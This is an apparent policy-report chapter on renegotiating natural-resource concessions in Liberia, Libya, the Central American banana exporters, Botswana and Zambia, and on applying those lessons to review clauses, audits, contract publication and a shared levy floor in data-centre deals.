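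Ellen Johnson Sirleaf became president of Liberia in January 2006 and promised to review every concession. A committee backed by foreign donors found 105 contracts from the interim period. It recommended accepting 52, cancelling 36 and renegotiating 14. Because the committee worked slowly, Sirleaf gave the two largest contracts to teams of ministers who reported directly to her. *Getting a Better Deal from the Extractive Sector* (Kaul, Heuty and Norman, 2009) reconstructs the talks from interviews with both sides. It was written for the president's office, so its praise of her leadership calls for some caution.

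The ministers began by gathering information. Lawyers and industry specialists advised them for free or at donors' expense. An expert on iron ore prices checked Mittal's proposals, and a rubber specialist modelled Firestone's profits. Firestone disputed the model but agreed to compare figures once the government had signed a strict confidentiality agreement. The advisers drafted texts and suggested compromises, but the officials did all the negotiating. No member of the negotiating team spoke without the chairman's permission, and when members disagreed they left the room to settle it.

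Liberia had few alternatives. Firestone was the largest employer after the government, with nearly 4,000 jobs, and the donors' committee warned that cancelling the Mittal contract would probably lead to long and costly arbitration. Under Vernon's theory, Mittal should have had a strong bargaining position, because it had spent little and could still leave. But ore prices were rising, and it did not want to lose the mine.

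Both companies insisted that their 2005 contracts were valid. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Mittal Steel in New Liberian Government Review Process*, a law firm's account closer to the company's view, the new government recognised the contracts' validity from the start. But Kaul and colleagues describe two days of argument with Mittal about validity, and a walkout by Firestone in March 2007. In both cases the negotiators set the question aside and discussed the terms.

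Liberia had another argument for renegotiating with Firestone. Their contract required the two sides to consult after a "profound change in circumstances", and the price of rubber had roughly doubled since 2005. In 1982, when rubber was cheap, Firestone had asked for relief, and Liberia had excused it from every tax except income tax. Firestone was therefore poorly placed to refuse talks after the price rose.

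| Term | Contract of 2005 | Amended contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mittal, ore price behind the royalty | The company's invoices to its own affiliates | A market price, as between independent companies |
| Mittal, railway and port | The company owned them | The state owns them and the company repairs them |
| Mittal, governing law | British | Liberian |
| Firestone, latest end date | 2091 | 2041 |
| Firestone, yearly rent per acre | 50 cents | $2 |
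| Firestone, highest income tax rate | 25 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Firestone, price of rubber sold to affiliates | Set within the group, with a 90-day government review | Prices on the Singapore and Malaysian markets |

The rent, which was 6 cents an acre in 1926, is the easiest gain to explain to voters but one of the smallest. The increase brings in about $178,000 a year on 118,990 acres. If Firestone sold $100 million of rubber to its affiliates at 5 per cent below the market price, it would move $5 million of profit abroad and save $1.5 million in tax. So the pricing rule could be worth more than eight times as much as the higher rent. In the Mittal deal, the two sides left the exact price formula to be settled before the first shipment.

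The ministers also left the companies room to profit. If later tax changes raise Firestone's bill more than 10 per cent above what it would have been under the 2007 rules, the company can claim the excess back. A Liberian official interviewed by IISD (2021), a development think tank, called the old contracts "scoop and ship" because companies exported raw materials with little local processing. Firestone agreed to build a $10 million factory to process wood from old rubber trees.

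After signing its new contract, Mittal raised its planned investment from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The Liberian government cited the new contracts as proof that investors trusted it. That may be so, but ore prices were rising, and Mittal might have expanded under the old terms too. Liberia was also lucky that few people wanted to defend the old contracts, which an unelected government had signed just before leaving office.

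The public had little say. Global Witness reports that Liberian groups asked for three months to examine the Firestone contract and got two days of consultation. Kaul and colleagues describe several months of debate, but by their own dates the contract became law on 31 March 2008, 38 days after the two sides signed it.

### Libya, 1970

Libya began preparing the bargaining position it used in 1970 with its 1955 petroleum law. The law limited how many concessions one company could hold and required each company to return a quarter of its land within five years and half within eight. The state could then offer that land to others. In 1966 Occidental, a small Californian company run by Armand Hammer, won blocks that larger companies had given up, and it soon became one of the country's biggest producers.

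In *Libyan Ultimatum*, Sampson quotes a former petroleum minister who said that Libya had preferred "independents", companies outside the seven that dominated world oil, because they had few interests elsewhere in the region and would explore quickly. By 1970 the independents produced half of Libya's oil.

The timing also favoured Libya, which supplied a quarter of Western Europe's oil. Libyan oil was low in sulphur and did not have to pass through the Suez Canal, which had been closed since the 1967 war. In May 1970, damage in Syria also shut the pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean.

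Muammar Gaddafi and other army officers overthrew Libya's king in September 1969. Their first prime minister had worked as a lawyer for Exxon and knew the business. The government asked for 40 cents more a barrel and began negotiating with each company separately. James Akins, the State Department's oil specialist, told the large companies that the demand was fair, but Exxon would not offer more than five cents.

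In May and June 1970 the Libyan government ordered Occidental to cut its output from 680,000 barrels a day to 500,000. It said the cut would protect the field, and many oilmen did think Occidental was pumping too fast. Occidental's chairman, Armand Hammer, had European refineries to supply and no other source of oil. He asked Exxon for replacement oil at close to cost, but Exxon offered only its normal price for outside buyers. In September Hammer agreed to pay 30 cents a barrel more, rising by two cents a year for five years, and to accept a tax rate of 58 per cent instead of 50.

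Libya was willing to lose output because the new terms gave it more income per barrel. If Occidental's official price rose from $2.23 to $2.53, a barrel cost 30 cents to produce and the royalty was 12.5 per cent, Libya's income rose from about $1.10 a barrel to $1.43. While the cut lasted, Libya earned $713,000 a day from 500,000 barrels, slightly less than the $751,000 it had earned from 680,000 barrels at the old rate. But the same terms across the country's 3.3 million barrels a day would bring in nearly $390 million more a year.

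The companies might have stopped this cheaply. Supplying the missing 180,000 barrels a day at a dollar below its normal price would have cost Exxon about $66 million a year. Shell refused to sign and lost 150,000 barrels a day. Its chairman, David Barran, believed that Europe could meet 85 to 90 per cent of its needs for at least six months without Libyan oil, but European governments would not take the risk. Socal and Texaco signed, and the others followed.

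In January 1971, 23 companies agreed on a "safety net" for any member that Libya singled out, but it came too late to restore the old terms. Iran, Iraq, Algeria and Kuwait had already asked for higher tax rates, and by the spring Libya had won a second increase, according to the magazine Resources.

The petroleum law gave Libya a company that could not leave, but the law did not cause the canal's closure or the damage to the pipeline. Without those events, Hammer might have found other oil, as Iran's customers had in 1951.

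Libya went much further after the 1970 settlement. It seized BP's interests in December 1971 over a political quarrel with Britain, and in September 1973 it took 51 per cent of nine other companies. Oil & Gas Journal's *Occidental has agreement to resume Libyan operations* (2005) puts output from Occidental's former fields at 155,000 barrels a day in 1986, compared with 660,000 in 1970. Ageing fields, weak world demand and American sanctions all contributed to the fall, so it does not show how much output Libya lost because of the settlement.

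### The banana tax of 1974

Unlike Libya, which bargained alone, the banana exporters tried to act together. In March 1974 seven Latin American governments agreed in Panama that the Central American members would move towards an export tax of $1 on each 18-kilogram box. According to López's *La Unión de Países Exportadores de Banano (UPEB) diez años después*, the companies suspended shipments, threatened to close plantations and refused to pay, and an American dockers' union boycotted goods from Costa Rica. Costa Rica, Honduras and Panama threatened to nationalise the plantations.

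The common rate of $1 collapsed within months, but the taxes remained. López takes the figures from the bulletin of the union the exporters formed that September.

| Country | Rate after the 1974 talks | Collected 1974–83 | Cut in 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 45 cents | $300.5 million | From 95 cents to 70 |
| Honduras | 25 cents | $163.3 million | From 50 cents to 40 |
| Panama | 35 cents | $148.5 million | From 60 cents to 42 |
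| Guatemala | 35 cents | $60.9 million | From 50 cents to nothing, in steps to 1985 |
| Nicaragua | Joined in 1979 | $9.3 million | None listed |

Honduras had first set its tax at 50 cents a box, which would have cost United Brands $7.5 million in 1974, according to the Library of Congress (2020). That implies exports of about 15 million boxes a year. After the $1.25 million bribe, Honduras halved the tax but promised to raise it by five cents a year. Assuming constant exports, the cut saved United Brands $3.75 million in the first year and $11.25 million, nine times the bribe, before the rate returned to 50 cents.

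American securities regulators began investigating after the company's chairman, Eli Black, died in February 1975, and their lawsuit made the payment public in April. Reports linked it to Honduras's president, Oswaldo López Arellano. The army removed him that month, after he refused to let investigators examine his foreign bank accounts. The tax remained in place, and by 1979 Honduras was collecting $24.6 million a year from it.

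Governments had little reliable information about the trade, so they chose the tax partly because officials could collect it just by counting boxes. The union then set up a documentation centre that helped local growers negotiate prices with the companies. Studies that López cites found that export prices rose by more than the tax, so American and European shoppers paid for it.

The union was less successful at finding an alternative to the companies. It set up a marketing firm, COMUNBANA, which shipped 5 million boxes from 1978 to 1982. World trade exceeded 300 million boxes a year. Yugoslavia took 72 per cent of COMUNBANA's shipments. The firm lacked capital and was badly run, and López also blames a boycott by the three large companies, which controlled about 70 per cent of world trade.

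So the governments could tax the fruit but still needed the companies to ship it. During the regional recession of 1982–83, the companies threatened closures and won the tax cuts in the table. International lenders also pressed Guatemala to abolish its export taxes. The agreement among the exporting countries was only morally binding, so a country that cut its rate faced no penalty.

### Botswana and De Beers

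Botswana slowly improved its terms through a series of contracts with De Beers. De Beers found diamonds at Orapa in 1967, and the government received 15 per cent of the mining company when it started in 1969. In 1975, when De Beers wanted to expand Orapa and open another mine nearby, the government raised its share to half. The mining company, now called Debswana, also opened Jwaneng, one of the richest diamond mines in the world.

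Ownership of the mines did not give Botswana control of sales. De Beers bought the rough stones, mixed them with stones from other countries and sold them in London. Under a 2011 agreement it moved this business to Gaborone, Botswana's capital, by the end of 2013. The state also set up its own company, the Okavango Diamond Company, to sell part of Debswana's output. The government could see from these sales what outside buyers would pay, and so could check the prices that De Beers paid Debswana.

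Talks on the next sales agreement began in 2018, according to TRT World's *Botswana signs delayed diamond sales deal with De Beers* (2025). In 2023 President Mokgweetsi Masisi threatened to end the partnership, and his government announced a plan to buy a stake in HB Antwerp, a Belgian diamond firm, which gave it at least the beginnings of an alternative to De Beers. The two sides agreed on the main terms that September and signed the final contract in February 2025, under a new president, Duma Boko.

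| | Before the deal | First five years | Next five years | Five-year extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State company's share of sales | 25% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| De Beers' share of sales | 75% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

In return, De Beers secured an extension of Debswana's mining licences from 2029 to 2054, Mining Technology reports. The 2029 expiry had been Botswana's best means of pressure, and the government will not have another like it for a generation. It can still seek a larger share of sales in 2035, but the extension depends on criteria the two sides have not published, according to National Jeweler, so voters cannot check whether De Beers is on course to meet them.

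The delay was also expensive. Diamond prices were high in 2021 and 2022, then slumped, partly because laboratory-grown stones became cheap. *Consortium moves to finalise De Beers acquisition from Anglo American* (Mckay, 2026) reports that rough prices fell 32 per cent to $105 a carat in the first half of 2026 and that De Beers lost $113 million before interest, tax and depreciation. A larger share of sales is worth less in such a market, and the state company has to find buyers for more stones.

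Anglo American is now selling its 85 per cent of De Beers. Botswana owns the other 15 per cent and had a right of first refusal, meaning it could buy the stake before an outsider did (Mining Weekly, *Botswana says Anglo picks De Beers buyer*, 2026). On 9 November Boko named the Global Diamond Consortium as the winning bidder and said that Botswana would double its holding to 30 per cent. Angola plans to take 10 per cent (Mishra, *Angola to buy 10% stake in De Beers*, 2026), and Namibia also wants a share. Anglo said that day that nobody had yet signed binding documents.

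At the low price of $1 billion that Mckay mentions for De Beers, another 15 per cent would cost Botswana about $150 million. At the $2.3 billion Anglo records in its accounts, it would cost about $345 million. Either amount is small beside what diamonds have earned the country. But the purchase would tie Botswana more closely to diamonds, whose price is already hurting its budget, and would still leave it with a minority stake of 30 per cent. Boko expects greater influence over strategy, but that will depend on which decisions the shareholders' agreement lets Botswana block.

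Botswana's patience, its own sales company and its geology each explain part of its success. De Beers kept prices up for decades by controlling most of the world's supply, and it could not have done that if Jwaneng's diamonds had gone to someone else. A country with an ordinary mine would have had much less bargaining power.

### Zambia's copper and the cases nobody records

Zambia got about as large a share as Botswana and did far worse. In 1969 it announced that it would take 51 per cent of its copper mines. It paid the owners, Anglo American and Roan Selection Trust, in dollar bonds, and paid them a fee to keep managing the mines and selling the copper. It ended the management and sales contracts a few years later, shortly before copper prices collapsed in 1975.

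The state company then had to fund much of the national budget and invested too little in the mines. Output fell from more than 700,000 tonnes in 1969 to about 250,000 in 2000, by which time the government had sold most of the industry back to private owners. De Beers, by contrast, still owned half of Debswana and had a reason to keep investing in it, and diamond prices were more stable.

Luck with prices clearly mattered, but it is hard to measure how much because failed attempts leave few records. When a company refuses to renegotiate, there is no second contract for scholars to compare with the first, and neither side has much reason to publicise the talks. In Liberia, for example, a committee wanted to renegotiate 14 contracts. Kaul and colleagues reported that the government had reopened or finished renegotiating seven of them, including five for oil, but they could not find out what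 had happened to the rest. A government that reads only about Libya and Botswana will probably overestimate its chances of success.

### Do renegotiations scare investors away?

A company that expects a government to reopen its contract will ask for better terms at the start or build somewhere else. A host that renegotiates one contract therefore gains on that contract but loses on all the later ones. A reputation for keeping agreements is worth most to small countries, because investors know less about them.

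The banana companies did shift some business. Standard Fruit left Nicaragua in October 1979, after the new revolutionary government said it would join the union, and left Honduras in December 1981, citing losses. In 1983 United Brands asked Honduras for tax relief while investing $30 million in Jamaica, which had no such tax. Colombia, which did not tax its bananas either, almost quadrupled its banana exports between 1975 and 1982.

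López points out that the union's share of the world market grew by 9 per cent from 1974 to 1982 despite the tax. But Colombia was a member, so its growth may hide losses by other members. Costa Rican growers complained that the tax had reduced their market share.

A contract that cannot change may not last, because a government with no agreed way to ask for more may cancel it or take the land back when circumstances change enough, as Iraq did with Law 80. Companies also ask for changes, as Firestone did in 1982. A clause that sets a date for renegotiation and limits what either side can demand would deter investors less than a contract that everybody expects to be broken, because investors worry more about surprises and large demands than about how often the two sides meet.

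### A review date for a data centre

In the compute deals described earlier, no host government reopened a signed contract and got better terms. Kenya had only a letter of intent, and at Loughton the customer left. Most deals are less than three years old and few governments have published theirs, so a government may have revised one without announcing it. For now, hosts have to rely on precedents from the older industries.

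The host's bargaining power peaks after each delivery of chips, so that is the natural time for a review. But if a company expects the government to demand a great deal once the chips are in place, it may not order them.

At the earlier 100-megawatt site, customers pay about $1,040 million in a normal year, and electricity and staff cost a little over $100 million. Once the machines are delivered, the company would rather pay the host government several hundred million dollars a year than abandon them. If it thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a $300 million demand, it would want another $30 million a year, about 3 per cent of revenue, before agreeing to build. Production costs are so similar between countries that this could be enough for the host country to lose the site.

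The contract can avoid the problem by fixing the limits of the review at signing. Suppose the electricity levy starts at $10 a megawatt-hour and each review can set it only between $5 and $15. The company can then lose at most $3.5 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of normal revenue. The following schedule uses that limit.

| Time | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A year before a planned chip order | The company says what it will buy, and both sides deal with power and export licences | The company could use the order to reopen payments, so the contract keeps them off the agenda |
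| Six months after delivery | The company opens its records to the host's auditor | The auditor needs prices for the new chips, not the old ones |
| Twelve months after delivery | The new levy and local commitments begin | The company has chips on site, and it knew the limits when it bought them |
| Five years after the last review, if no delivery has triggered another | A review takes place anyway | The company might otherwise buy chips in small batches to avoid one |

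If the two sides cannot agree, each could submit a final offer, and an independent expert would have to choose one without changing it, so an extreme demand would probably lose. The review should not change the income tax rate, because the tax promise described earlier holds for five years after each delivery. The contract also has to exempt the levy's agreed range from that promise, or the company could deduct any increase in the levy from its tax.

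Prices can change sharply between reviews. A clause like Firestone's could require the two sides to meet early if rental prices for comparable chips stay more than 40 per cent above or below the forecast for a year. The clause should specify a number, because the two sides could disagree about what counts as a "profound change". It should also apply when prices fall, so that a company in a slump can ask for a lower levy.

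### What to find out and what to ask for

The audit has to cover both the local cost-plus company and the foreign affiliate that sells the computing. The auditor needs to know how many chip-hours were sold, what final customers paid, and any free services or discounts that affected the price. As in Liberia, the host can promise to keep these figures confidential, and an independent auditor can report only the totals.

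Botswana's sales company suggests another source of information. The host could have an option to buy up to 2 per cent of the chip-hours at the price the company reports for tax, and to resell them to customers that the export licences allow. If the hours sold for far more, the host would know the reported price was too low.

This right would not by itself stop a company from cheating. If the company understated its price by 10 per cent in a normal year, it would report $104 million less profit and save about $21 million in tax at 20 per cent, while selling cheap hours to the host would cost it only about $2 million. The two amounts would match only if the host could buy 20 per cent of the hours, the same as the tax rate. The smaller right would still give the auditor useful evidence, and unlike a purchase guarantee it costs the host nothing in a slump.

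A host can also agree at signing how it will share in a boom. In a normal year the owner earns only its 10 per cent return, so the host has little to ask for. If the host took 10 per cent of customer payments above $1,400 million a year, it would receive nothing in a normal year or a slump, and $100 million in the boom year of the earlier example, when revenue is $2,400 million. The company could afford that, and would find it easier to accept before anyone knew whether the boom would come.

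A host without an alternative will still negotiate badly. Before each review, it should ask other operators what they would pay for the site's power and buildings, and the contract should let it share the technical drawings with them. Libya could press Occidental partly because other companies produced the rest of its oil. A government with one campus and one operator risks losing all its compute income in a dispute.

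### Publishing the contract

Liberia printed both amended contracts as handbills and broadcast the legislature's hearings live on radio, but Kaul and colleagues found the contracts hard to obtain afterwards. A host can put the full text on a public website on the day of signing and add later amendments and side letters to it. Officials who take over in ten years will then know what the state agreed to, and neighbouring governments can compare terms.

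Companies worry that publishing contracts will reveal their prices to rivals, which justifies withholding a few figures, such as the price paid for chips, for a few years. They also worry that every other host will ask for the best terms they have ever given, but that is a reason for a host to want publication. Libya's settlement led four other governments to ask for more within months, because they knew about it.

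Confidentiality during the talks is easier to defend. Liberia's negotiators believed that bargaining through the newspapers would have ruined their chances, and Firestone would not have shared its figures without a promise of secrecy. A fair compromise is to negotiate in private and then publish the text at least 90 days before parliament votes, which would have met the Liberian groups' request.

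Publishing concession terms makes a bribed concession easier to notice, though it does not stop bribery. If every banana-exporting country had published its export tax rate and its reasons for changing it, Honduras would have had to explain in 1974 why it was charging half the rate it had announced.

### A floor that neighbours can keep

The banana exporters aimed for a high uniform rate, which gave each member a large incentive to undercut the others. Compute hosts could instead agree on a low minimum and leave each country free to charge more. With a minimum of $5 a megawatt-hour, a government that broke the agreement could save the 100-megawatt site only $3.5 million a year, and few companies would move a $4 billion project for that. With a common levy of $74, which would match the profit tax in a normal year, it could offer savings of $52 million a year.

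The agreement should be a treaty that each parliament ratifies, because the banana exporters' promises had no legal force. It should require members to report any exemption to the others within 30 days, and allow them to stop applying the floor if another member breaks it. The countries most likely to compete for the same customers need to join from the start. Ecuador, the world's second-largest banana exporter, refused to join the union, and Colombia joined without charging the tax. Getting the main competitors to join is easier for a small group of hosts that share cables and a power grid than it was for the banana exporters.
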